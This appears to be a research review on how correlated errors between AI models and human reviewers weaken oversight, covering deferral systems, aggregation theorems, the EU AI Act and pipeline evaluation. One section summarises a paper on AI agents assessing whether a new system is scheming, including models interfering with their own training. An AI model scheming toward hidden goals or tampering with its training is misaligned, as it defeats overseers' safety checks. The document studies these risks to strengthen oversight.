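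Reviews may be more vulnerable, at least when the reviewer is a language model. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models suggested answers, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Over more than ten million trials, models adopted a suggestion more readily if they already leaned towards it. Wrong suggestions that matched a model's own typical mistakes therefore reduced its accuracy more than random errors did at the same rate. In logic problems, models used 93% to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. A model's use of an earlier answer is thus weaker evidence that the answer is correct than an explicit check would be.

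Arbitration helps if the arbitrator is more reliable or less exposed to the bias. In one trial, the claim that *The Hobbit* had not been published on 21 September 1937 was initially labelled "refuted", which was correct. But the reviewer and the new labeller both received a background note that gave the date as 22 September, and both judged the claim to be supported. JABER switched to this wrong label and gave it a 76% chance of being right. Because it also estimated that the note might have influenced both judgements, it called in an arbitrator, which looked up the date without seeing the note and restored the correct label.

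### How much JABER improves decisions

Most of the evidence for JABER comes from simulations that generated data from its own formula and gave it the true values of w, d and the other parameters. In six simulated settings with heavy penalties for mistakes, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4% to 10% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for a system that treated reviews as independent. Its total cost, including penalties, was 2% to 11% lower. Tracking the four combinations instead of the two separate probabilities had an average benefit of 4.65% across 25 settings. Planning several steps ahead instead of one reduced costs by about 10% with heavy penalties and 3% with lighter ones.

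With lighter penalties, JABER accepted more wrong labels than the system with separate probabilities in five of the six settings, because the penalty for checking outweighed the penalty for the mistakes.

In a small test with real judgements, Yang and colleagues estimated the parameters from 16 factual claims and tested JABER on 40 others, eight of which began with the wrong label. The reviewer, the labeller and the arbitrator were all language models, and the researchers created the shared bias by giving the reviewer and the labeller background notes that were sometimes misleading. JABER got all 40 labels right, and the system that assumed independence got 39. A system that tracked the two probabilities separately also got all 40 right, at a cost 2.7% higher than JABER's. A fixed order of checks that used JABER's probabilities and could stop early got all 40 right at the same cost as JABER.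 When the penalties were smaller, JABER's cost was 19% higher than that of the system with separate probabilities.

In a test on health questions, JABER estimated that fresh labels were right 73% of the time, when the actual figure was 80%. It left every question unresolved, although buying a fresh label would have cost less over part of the price range. Its estimates also require someone to name the possible biases and find a visible cue for each, such as reply length. A shared blind spot that nobody knows about won't be among JABER's explanations, and the remaining explanations can still lead to false certainty.

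### Calibrated confidence guarantees no gain

When the human and the model disagree, following whichever is more confident can be less accurate than following either one alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes/no answer. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party in any situation. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except when there are ties at 50% or another party is completely certain.

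The proof constructs a situation in which any other rule fails. The same construction gives this example with 1,800 patients, where the percentages are estimated chances that a patient is ill.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Healthy | 75% | 33% | Ill (wrong) |
| 600 | Ill | 75% | 100% | Ill |
| 100 | Ill | 100% | 33% | Ill |
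| 200 | Healthy | 33% | 75% | Ill (wrong) |
| 600 | Ill | 100% | 75% | Ill |
| 100 | Ill | 33% | 100% | Ill |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives an estimate of 75% to 800 patients, and 600 of them are ill. The doctor alone makes 300 errors, on the 200 patients in the first row and the 100 in the last. The model alone also makes 300. Following the more confident party produces 400 errors, and so does averaging the two estimates.

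The rule fails because the doctor's 75% is right on average for those 800 patients, but none of the 200 of them to whom the model gives 33% is ill. Calibration describes each party's estimates separately, so it doesn't determine the chance of illness for patients who receive a particular pair of estimates.

Complete certainty is the exception because a calibrated estimate of 100% is always right, whatever the other party believes. Following the doctor except when the model is certain reduces the errors to 200. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. But an estimate of 95% isn't enough for the guarantee, and real doctors and models are sometimes wrong when they claim certainty. If both are certain of the same wrong answer, neither is calibrated, so the theorem's exception doesn't apply.

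The theorem applies to the share of yes/no answers that are right. If probabilities are instead judged by squared error, their average is never less accurate than the less accurate party. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

### When a cautious decision-maker is sure to gain

Byun and Wilder find a similar limit for numerical estimates. Their decision-maker has a human estimate and wants to use a model's estimate only if doing so can't increase the expected squared error and might reduce it. The decision-maker knows how accurate the human is and how closely the two estimates track each other, but not how closely the model tracks the truth. This is common because model predictions are easy to collect, while outcomes may be slow or expensive to observe.

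They prove that adding some positive multiple of the model's estimate to the human's is sure to help if and only if

γ < δ · Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H).

Here θ is the true value and φ_H is the human's estimate, which has nothing to do with the error correlation φ. The other symbols are:

- δ, the lowest covariance between the model's estimate and the truth that the decision-maker considers possible;
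- γ, the highest possible covariance between the human's errors and the model's;
- Var(φ_H | θ), the variance of the human's estimates when the true value is fixed, which is pure noise;
- Var(φ_H), the variance of the human's estimates over all cases.

The fraction is therefore the proportion of the variation in the human's estimates that is noise. As the human and the model share more errors, the model must be more accurate, or the human noisier, for adding the model to be safe.

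Suppose a doctor and a model predict how long patients will stay in hospital, with every figure measured as a difference from the average stay. True stays have a variance of 25. The doctor's estimates have a variance of 20, of which 4 is noise, and a mean squared error of 5. The model's estimates also have a variance of 20, and the hospital is confident that their covariance with the truth is at least 15. The right-hand side is 15 × 4/20 = 3, so γ must be below 3.

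The hospital can measure the covariance between the two sets of estimates. If it is 14, at least 0.8 × 15 = 12 of it comes from both tracking the truth, which leaves at most γ = 2 for shared errors. The condition holds, and the guaranteed reduction in squared error is (3 − 2)²/20 = 0.05, or 1% of the doctor's error. If the covariance is 12, γ is 0 and the guaranteed reduction is 0.45, or 9%. If it is 16, γ is 4 and there is no guarantee.

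With these assumptions, the condition is simply that the model's covariance with the truth must be certain to exceed its covariance with the human. In the last case, the model's covariance with the doctor is 16. If its covariance with the truth were 17, the hospital should add a twentieth of the model's estimate to the doctor's. If it were 15, the hospital should subtract a twentieth, because the model's estimate would then be more informative about the doctor's error than about the patient. Either adjustment would help if the hospital knew which one to make. Byun and Wilder prove that once the covariances are known, the model's estimate helps unless it adds nothing to the human's.

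### Whether to plan for the worst case

Both theorems require a guarantee that holds however the parties' errors are related. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) derives the best strategy under this standard for someone who understands each source separately but not how the sources are correlated. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the best strategy is to use the better source and ignore the other.

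In one example, half the patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients. A fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Treating everyone with a cough is worth ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient on average. Treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5.

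If the symptoms were independent among patients with the same disease, the best rule would also treat patients who have neither symptom, and would be worth 8.75. Under the worst correlation, that rule would be worth only 7.5. Ignoring fever gives up at most 0.25 if the symptoms are independent and avoids a loss of 1 under the worst correlation, so it is a good choice for someone who has no idea how the symptoms are correlated.

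A third action can make the second source useful again. de Oliveira and colleagues add a more aggressive treatment, worth 50 for Covid and −50 for flu. The cautious strategy now gives the aggressive treatment when both symptoms point to Covid, no treatment when both point to flu, and the original treatment when they conflict. It uses cough to decide whether to treat at all and fever to decide whether to treat aggressively, because cough is the better guide to the first choice and fever to the second. A human reviewer could be useful in the same way if they were better than the model at one of the choices, such as whether a case needs a further test. If the model is better at every choice, the cautious strategy does not use the human's judgment.

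With two states, a cautious strategy can also always take the action that every source recommends. This makes agreed advice reasonable to follow, but it doesn't show that the advice is probably right. At φ = 0.4, the agreed answers in the running example are wrong 8.1% of the time, which may be too often to justify skipping a cheap extra test.

The worst case is a poor standard if the hospital has records of both parties' answers and reliable correct answers. In the example with 1,800 patients, such records would show that every patient given an estimate of 75% by one party and 33% by the other is healthy, and that all the others are ill. A rule based on the records would make no errors, compared with 300 for either party alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either independence, which nobody can ensure between a human and a model, or data on how the two behave together.

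With no data on joint errors, the share of agreed answers that are wrong in the running example could be anything from 0% to 11.1%. Even a modest sample would narrow that range. If the true share were 8.1% and the hospital had correct answers for 200 randomly chosen agreed items, the 95% confidence interval would typically be about 4% to 12%. That is still wide, but it excludes the 2.7% expected if errors were independent.

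Some researchers have looked for standards between assuming full knowledge of the correlation and assuming none. As de Oliveira and colleagues recount, Levy and Razin (2020) assume a limit on how strong the correlation can be, while others minimise regret, the shortfall from what the decision-maker could have achieved with full knowledge. Assuming a limit suits a hospital with some joint data, because it can estimate the limit from those data.

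But a sample of 200 past cases will probably contain only a few examples of a rare disease, if any, and none of a new one. It would make sense to use the measured correlation for familiar cases and assume the worst-case correlation for cases unlike any in the sample. Even this isn't completely safe, because the worst-case strategy assumes that each source's accuracy is known, and for a new disease it may not be.

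### Correcting an answer after paying for it

A deferral system usually either accepts or rejects the human's answer. With enough outcome data, it can also correct the answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who follows daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. The system can make these forecasts good by subtracting the usual excess.

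Correcting an expert's bias can change whether the expert is worth asking. Suppose the outcome is always 0.3 or −0.3 and the model always predicts 0, for a squared error of 0.09. An expert's answers are always 0.2 too high, for a squared error of 0.04, and the expert charges a fee of 0.06. With the raw answers, the error plus the fee is 0.10, so a router would never defer to the expert. Subtracting 0.2 from each answer removes the error and leaves only the 0.06 fee, which is below the model's 0.09, so the router should always defer.

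The method of Montreuil and colleagues chooses the expert and the correction formula before seeing the answer. The final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h),

where M is the expert's answer, h is the system's own prediction, and Δ is a formula learned from past cases. A difficulty is that an expert's early results look bad while the system is still learning the correction, and a system that stops asking never finishes learning. The method therefore gives experts some benefit of the doubt. If the best corrections and their remaining errors follow simple linear patterns, its average cost approaches that of the best choices available to a system that knew those patterns from the start.

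On one artificial and three weather datasets, the method's costs were 2% to 7% lower than those of the best of seven alternatives that used the experts' answers unchanged. The experts were other models or simulated sensors. A person's errors may be less stable than theirs, and people may change how they answer once they learn that a system adjusts their answers.

This approach can remove some shared errors that a router can't. If the forecaster and the model are both three degrees too high, they agree, so choosing between them doesn't help. The formula can learn to subtract three degrees even when M − h is zero, because the system finds out the true temperature every time. Where nobody learns the outcome, or the only record of it is the expert's own opinion, the error stays hidden. A yes/no answer is also harder to correct, because it can only be reversed, and reversing it helps only if the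 system can recognise a group of items on which the agreed answer is wrong more often than right.

### Many research results, one assumption

Agreement can also mislead people who combine a large body of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. This research would feed into an overall estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate could be badly wrong even if every paper is sound, because the papers' uncertainties are correlated.

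In the paper's example, agents produce ten papers, each giving evidence that the new system isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If we treat the ten results as independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, some 80 times higher. A thousand more papers based on the same theory couldn't bring it below 2%, just as more reviews couldn't raise JABER's confidence above 90%.

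The paper identifies three sources of correlation. Agents may share training data, internal parameters and flaws in their training rewards. Their human reviewers may share biases. The research may also reuse the same methods and assumptions. Human research also has the last two problems, but the paper argues that copies of one model would add to the correlation and produce far more results to track.

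Checking the papers in pairs might not reveal that their results depend on one another, because results can be dependent as a group even if every pair is independent. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record each outcome and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The dependence can also change suddenly. If many papers assume that a model can't interfere with its own training, they will fail together once a model learns how.

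One partial remedy, from safety engineering, is to draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with probabilities that shows which evidence depends on which assumptions. In the example of the ten papers, the network would show that all ten rest on one theory, so nobody would count them as ten separate reasons. But it can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

The paper also suggests "compactification", in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check carefully. Another agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies score higher the better it does. Having fewer results leaves fewer correlations to work out. But a high score shows only that the new studies preserve the original conclusions. If all the original studies relied on a false theory, new studies that relied on the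 same theory could score just as well.

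## Designing review so that checks do not fail together

An organisation can reduce the dependence between its checks before anyone gives an answer by choosing who the reviewers are, which items they receive, what they see and what evidence they use. All of these choices have drawbacks, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

### Recording the human's answer first

The simplest change is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. They can revise it afterwards, but the system keeps both versions.

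In the running example with φ = 0.4, a doctor who answers alone disagrees with the model on 164 of 1,000 items and is right on 32 of those. Suppose the doctor then sees the model's answers and switches to them in 70% of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. (The ChatBench workers followed GPT-4o about that often.) The doctor's accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, but only 49 disagreements remain, and the doctor corrects about 10 of the model's errors instead of 32. When the two agree, they are wrong 9.5% of the time, close to the model's own error rate of 10%. If the hospital instead uses the answers the doctor gave before seeing the model's, 8.1% of the agreed answers are wrong, and it has 164 disagreements to investigate.

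A blind first answer stops the model's output from adding to the 68 errors that the doctor and the model make separately, but it doesn't prevent any of those 68. It also takes more time, because the doctor has to work through every item in full. A doctor who knows that the model's answer is coming may put less effort into their own answer.

The evidence for this design is indirect. It comes from comparing people who saw a model's output with people who didn't. In Shi and colleagues' observational comparison, the unassisted panels were better correctors. An older experiment assigned the conditions at random.

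### Telling the reviewer that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which is hard to tell when the animal is distant or camouflaged. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 pictures that a model had deferred. They told participants about the deferral for some pictures and showed them the model's prediction for some. The table gives the participants' accuracy, with the right-hand column calculated from published averages.

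| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. On pictures the model got wrong, seeing only its prediction reduced their accuracy from 50.6% in the other conditions to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

When people saw the model's prediction without any message about deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on pictures the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on pictures it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because people working alone already agreed with the model on about 70% of the pictures it got right, which left few answers for the prediction to change. They agreed on only 45% of those it got wrong. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the model was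 right on exactly half. With effects of this size, showing the prediction would raise overall accuracy only if the model were right on more than 63% of the deferred pictures.

People's errors still correlated with the model's when its prediction was hidden from them. They were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which implies a φ of about 0.16.

It is less clear why mentioning the deferral helped. The researchers suspect that people expected a hard picture and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people took. If they are right, the benefit could wear off in a real queue, where every item would carry the same message. The researchers also warn that the results may not hold for other data or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test both did better with the deferral message, but the other effects differed between them.

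*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) mentions only a handful of studies on how deferral affects the people who receive the items. In one, Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people felt more capable and more satisfied working on deferred items than on randomly chosen ones. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) objected that deferral leaves the expert to solve the hardest cases without help. A possible compromise is to show evidence without a verdict, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

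### Sending some confident answers to review

The model was unsure about every picture in that experiment. If a router defers only such items to humans, nobody checks the model's confident answers.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* explains how this can perpetuate itself. When the system accepts a model's answer, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. A lucky early run at some confidence level can therefore make that level look reliable, and the system then stops collecting the reviews that would correct the error. The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. In a run of 50,000 queries, it treats a confidence level with 9 right answers in 10 reviews as only 16% accurate, and one with 90 right answers in 100 as 68% accurate. Queries at levels with few reviews therefore keep going to people until there is more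 evidence.

But the analysis assumes that the experts are always right. If they make the same mistakes as the model, their reviews will confirm its wrong answers, and the algorithm will learn to rely on the model for those items.

A simpler design sends a fixed random share of confident answers to review, however good the record looks. This corrects few errors, since reviewing 5% of confident answers can catch only about 5% of the errors among them. Its main value is revealing a kind of item that the model gets wrong. In the earlier example, the rare type makes up 20 of every 1,000 items. The model is wrong on 60% of items of this type, and doctors are wrong on 70%. A hospital that handles 100,000 items and reviews 5% of the confident ones would review about 100 of this type, including about 60 model errors. The doctors would be right on about 30 of the 100, so they could correct at most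 30 of those errors. If their mistakes overlapped with the model's as much as possible, they would correct none.

Random review works best when the reviewer has better evidence than the doctors who handle the ordinary queue. When the reviewer disagrees with the model, it makes more sense to investigate than to automatically replace the model's answer. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people were less accurate than the model on sentences where the model was confident, so using the human verdict on a random 5% of them, or 82 sentences, would have lost about eight right answers. How many items to sample depends on how rare the errors are and needs to be tested.

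### Checks that rest on other evidence

Two reviewers who read the same document can both miss an error because nothing in the document reveals it. Zietsman (2026) makes this argument about AI models that review code written by AI models. Without a separate statement of what the program should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Zietsman recommends first writing an executable specification, a list of concrete cases with required results that a computer runs against the code. For example, if ten items appear five to a page, the second page must contain items 6 to 10.

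Zietsman compared the two kinds of check in three small experiments. Each used five short functions with one planted bug each, and a model reviewed each function five times. Claude caught textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, every time. It did worse on bugs that broke a professional convention not written in the code. For example, it never noticed that one function estimated interest rates with a different formula from the one bond markets use.

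The third experiment added reviewers from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes' worth instead of 30. Only Google's Gemini caught the error, and it did so in every run. Claude confidently gave the swapped values as the official rule in all five runs. Another function broke the medical coding rule that an external cause of injury can't be a patient's principal diagnosis. None of the four models caught this in any run, so using models from different companies didn't help there.

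The executable specifications caught every bug, but this was almost certain because their author knew where the bugs were. Zietsman calls the results directional because each experiment had only five bugs. Newer models may know more of these conventions, but no model can learn a rule from public text if the rule exists only in a company's internal policy.

An external check reduces joint error because it fails for different reasons than the reviewer does. A reviewer may miss a bug because the code looks plausible, but a test can still catch it if one of its cases covers it. This advantage disappears if whoever wrote the test shares the misconception that caused the bug. A programmer who misremembers an aviation fuel rule and writes both the function and its test from memory will produce code that passes. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models mirrored the models'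 own errors. The test's expected result therefore has to come from an independent source, such as the published aviation rules.

A biopsy gives a hospital evidence that neither its radiologist nor its software could get from the scan, while a second radiologist only rereads the same scan. Biopsies are expensive and carry risks, and many decisions have no equivalent test. Looking up a written rule is easier. In a first version of Zietsman's second experiment, comments in the code stated the conventions, so the reviewing model could check the code against them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to test review without a specification.

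### Choosing reviewers for different errors

When only another opinion is available, an organisation can still choose whose opinion to get. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two candidates to answer the same 1,000 yes/no items as its model, which is wrong on 100 of them. The hospital will accept an answer when the person and the model agree, and send disagreements to a specialist.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
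|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Error correlation with the model (φ) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both wrong | 55 | 32 |
| Disagreements sent to the specialist | 90 | 236 |
| Final errors if the specialist is always right | 55 | 32 |
| Final errors if the specialist is wrong 10% of the time | 64 | 56 |

The second candidate is the better check despite making twice as many mistakes. Choosing the second candidate leads to 146 more referrals, or about six for each error avoided, so the choice depends on whether avoiding an error is worth that many referrals. If the specialist is wrong on more than about 16% of the referred items, the first candidate leaves fewer errors. The first candidate is also better at answering in the model's place, because then only the candidate's own errors count.

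Most methods for deferring to several experts treat the model and the experts as substitutes. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), for example, assigns each expert a cost, such as a penalty for errors plus a fee, and sends each item to either the model or one expert. Because only one of them decides each item, it doesn't matter whether their errors overlap, just as it doesn't with a single expert.

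Correlation between experts' errors matters once several experts vote. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can consult k of the available experts or answers at once. Its loss adds up their individual costs, so the set that minimizes the expected loss is always the k with the lowest expected costs. Suppose three experts are all wrong on the same 10% of items, and two others are each wrong on 15%, independently of everyone else. If all five charge the same fee, a system that consults three experts will choose the three who make the same mistakes, and their majority vote will be wrong on 10% of items. A majority vote of one of them and the two less accurate experts would be wrong on only 4.8%.

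The method can also learn how many experts to consult for each item, and can train that number on the majority vote's errors. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this raised the vote's accuracy to 95.53%, compared with 94.7% for the best fixed number. But it wouldn't help with the five experts here, because the three duplicates always rank first and outvote the other two even when all five vote.

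*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and the extra information to give that expert. It estimates each option's error rate separately for items that a fixed reference expert gets right and items that the reference expert gets wrong, which is closer to what a hospital needs. In the paper's example, the reference expert fails on 20% of items, and another option is wrong on 10% of the items that the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The system uses only the overall average of these rates, which is 20%. But the separate rates also imply that both fail on 12% of items, three times what independence predicts, and that φ is 0.5. Someone choosing a second check could use those figures directly.

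Adding experts also makes training harder. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Experts Hurt* that learning which expert to trust is difficult, that this difficulty leaves the model itself poorly fitted, and that remedies designed for a single expert don't solve the problem. They propose a method that reduces it to something like the single-expert case.

### Making reviewers work differently

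An organisation that lacks records of who fails on what can require its reviewers to use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this forced diversity, and uses natural diversity for the differences that arise when separate teams work however they like. The theory comes from Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), which extends Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of difficulty to teams with different methods.

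Suppose there are two equally common types of item. Reviewers who use method A fail on 4% of the first type and 16% of the second, and for method B the rates are reversed. Every reviewer fails on 10% of items overall. If errors are independent on each single item, two reviewers who share a method both fail on

(0.04² + 0.16²) / 2 = 1.36% of items,

while one reviewer of each kind both fail on

0.04 × 0.16 = 0.64%.

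If the two reviewers failed independently, both would fail in 1% of cases. The mixed pair does better because each method is strong where the other is weak, so the covariance of their difficulties is negative. Even when the covariance is positive, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is at most √(rate for two As × rate for two Bs). Mixing therefore can't raise the joint failure rate if the two same-method pairs do equally well. If method B is much worse, two reviewers who both use method A may still be the best choice.

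Littlewood and Miller show that two methods can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but a particular pair may not. A hospital might have one radiologist read the scan before the patient's history and another start from the history. It would then have to measure whether the two find different patients hard. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the actual level of dependence is hard to assess even for software, which engineers can run on as many test inputs as they like.

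### Skewed queues

Reviewers chosen based on their past errors may not keep making the same errors once deferral starts, because deferral changes the mix of items they see, and this can change their accuracy.

Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of scans in the rarer class. Models tend to be uncertain about classes that were rare in training, so these classes can make up a much larger share of a reviewer's queue than of the hospital's patients.

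The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. They randomly assigned people to queues with different mixes of these pictures. Two of the figures for non-smooth galaxies are calculated from the published averages.

| Smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |
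| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |

People did worst on whichever class was most common in their queue. In research on airport screening, by contrast, screeners tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the skewed queues, the longer the run, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched answers. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants weren't astronomers and received no feedback.

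If a model tends to mistake a rare disease for a common one, its review queue may fill up with the rare disease, and reviewers who expect more variety may start making the same mistake. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they didn't test this. Adding randomly chosen items that the model is confident about would also help, because most of them belong to the common class. This could add a lot of work, since a queue of 90 rare items and 10 common ones would need another 80 common ones to be balanced.

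### Fatigue and limited capacity

Reviewers' accuracy also changes over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning.

Mistakes caused by fatigue should overlap little with a model's, but they can make φ misleading. Suppose the doctor in the running example becomes tired and gets wrong a random quarter of the cases they previously got right. These random errors lower φ from 0.4 to about 0.24, so the doctor's errors look more independent of the model's. But the doctor is now a worse check, because they can correct only 24 of the model's errors instead of 32.

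Mou and colleagues train a router that uses the time and whether the expert was right on recently deferred items. It defers more while the expert is doing well and less as the expert's performance declines. In tests on pictures, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, it raised the whole system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over an ordinary router. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes over time. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

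A hospital would need correct answers to train such a router, and it would need them quickly to detect when a doctor was having an unusually bad day. Managers could also use the records it collected to monitor individual doctors, a risk the paper acknowledges. Once the router stops deferring to a tired doctor, it gets no data on whether the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to find out, which is again random review, this time used to check the human.

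Even a rested reviewer can handle only a limited number of items. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the router compares the expected penalty for a wrong answer with the penalty for a review, including the delay it causes for other items. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 1 for a review, and 0.1 per round for each waiting item, and the reviewer has an even chance of finishing an item in each round. If we ignore later arrivals, the router should defer answers less than 89% likely to be right when the queue is empty. When 19 items are waiting, the threshold falls to 51%.

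This rule makes good use of the expert if the expert is never wrong, as the paper assumes. If the expert can make mistakes, a long queue is a problem because it limits review to the items that are hardest for the model, which are often hard for people too. A long queue also leaves no time for random checks of confident answers unless the organisation reserves some.

### Two people and one match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on a surveillance camera. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate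 under EU or national law.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The Act's high-risk obligations were due to start in August 2026, but a new regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements as reasons for changing the Act. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text sets fixed delays, whereas the European Commission had wanted to link the start to the readiness of the standards. The Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest start for this category of system.

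Having two people check the software's match separately is useful because it should at least stop the second from deferring to the first. But their errors still aren't independent if both compare the same two photographs, because the resemblance that misled the software can mislead them both.

Suppose half of a system's false matches are close look-alikes, which 80% of trained verifiers would confirm, and the other half are less similar, which 20% would confirm. A single verifier would then confirm half of all false matches. Two verifiers would both confirm 25% if their errors were independent, but here they would both confirm 34%, even if they never spoke to each other, because the first confirmation makes it likely that the match is a close look-alike. If a larger database made every false match a close look-alike, both would confirm 64%. In the Detroit case, two officers could each have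 compared Robert Williams's licence photograph with the same video still and honestly confirmed the match.

The preamble to the Act says that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not what evidence each used. A stronger rule would have one person compare the faces and the other look for evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance, such as fingerprints, phone records or proof that the suspect was somewhere else. This would take longer, and sometimes no such evidence exists. When there is none, the police could still use trained facial examiners, who made far fewer errors than passport officers in White and colleagues' study. They could also mix in pairs of photographs known to show different people, to measure how often each examiner confirms a false match.

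## Testing a pipeline of models and human reviewers

High overall accuracy doesn't show that the human in a pipeline is catching anything. If the model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves every answer unread will also be right 95% of the time. A useful test has to report at least four other results:

- the gain over the better single party, human or model;
- the human's accuracy on the items the model gets wrong and, separately, on the items it gets right;
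- the rate of confident joint error;
- all of these for each kind of item that matters.

### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose a hospital tests its pipeline on 1,000 yes/no cases, 900 of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind. The model alone is right on 800 of the common cases and 50 of the rare ones. One group of doctors answers alone, and a similar group answers after seeing the model's output.

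| | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 79% | 87.5% |
| Right where the model is right (850 cases) | 700 | 830 |
| Right where the model is wrong (150 cases) | 90 | 45 |
| Doctor and model both wrong, both at least 90% sure | 1.5% | 6% |
| Accuracy on common cases | 79.4% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy on rare cases | 75% | 55% |

The assisted doctors beat the unassisted ones by 8.5 percentage points and the model by 2.5, so the team achieves complementarity. But they correct only half as many of the model's errors as the unassisted doctors do, and φ rises from 0.20 to 0.73. The overall figures also don't show that assistance makes the doctors much worse on rare cases. If staff can recognise a rare case in advance, the hospital should show the model's output only for common ones, which would raise overall accuracy to 89.5%.

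Averages from real studies can hide even larger differences. In the study by Shi and colleagues, showing people Sonnet's candidate answers changed overall accuracy by less than a point, but accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness and fell by 26.3 points on factual questions that called for a web search. Both kinds of assistance also made people worse at recognising dangerous plans for a household robot. Unassisted panels judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for assisted panels. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so a single score for the robot task would have combined the loss in safety with a gain in convenience.

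Xu and colleagues gave people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on items where the model had low confidence. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the 5.3-point increase could be due to chance. People mostly gained by adopting the model's correct answers.

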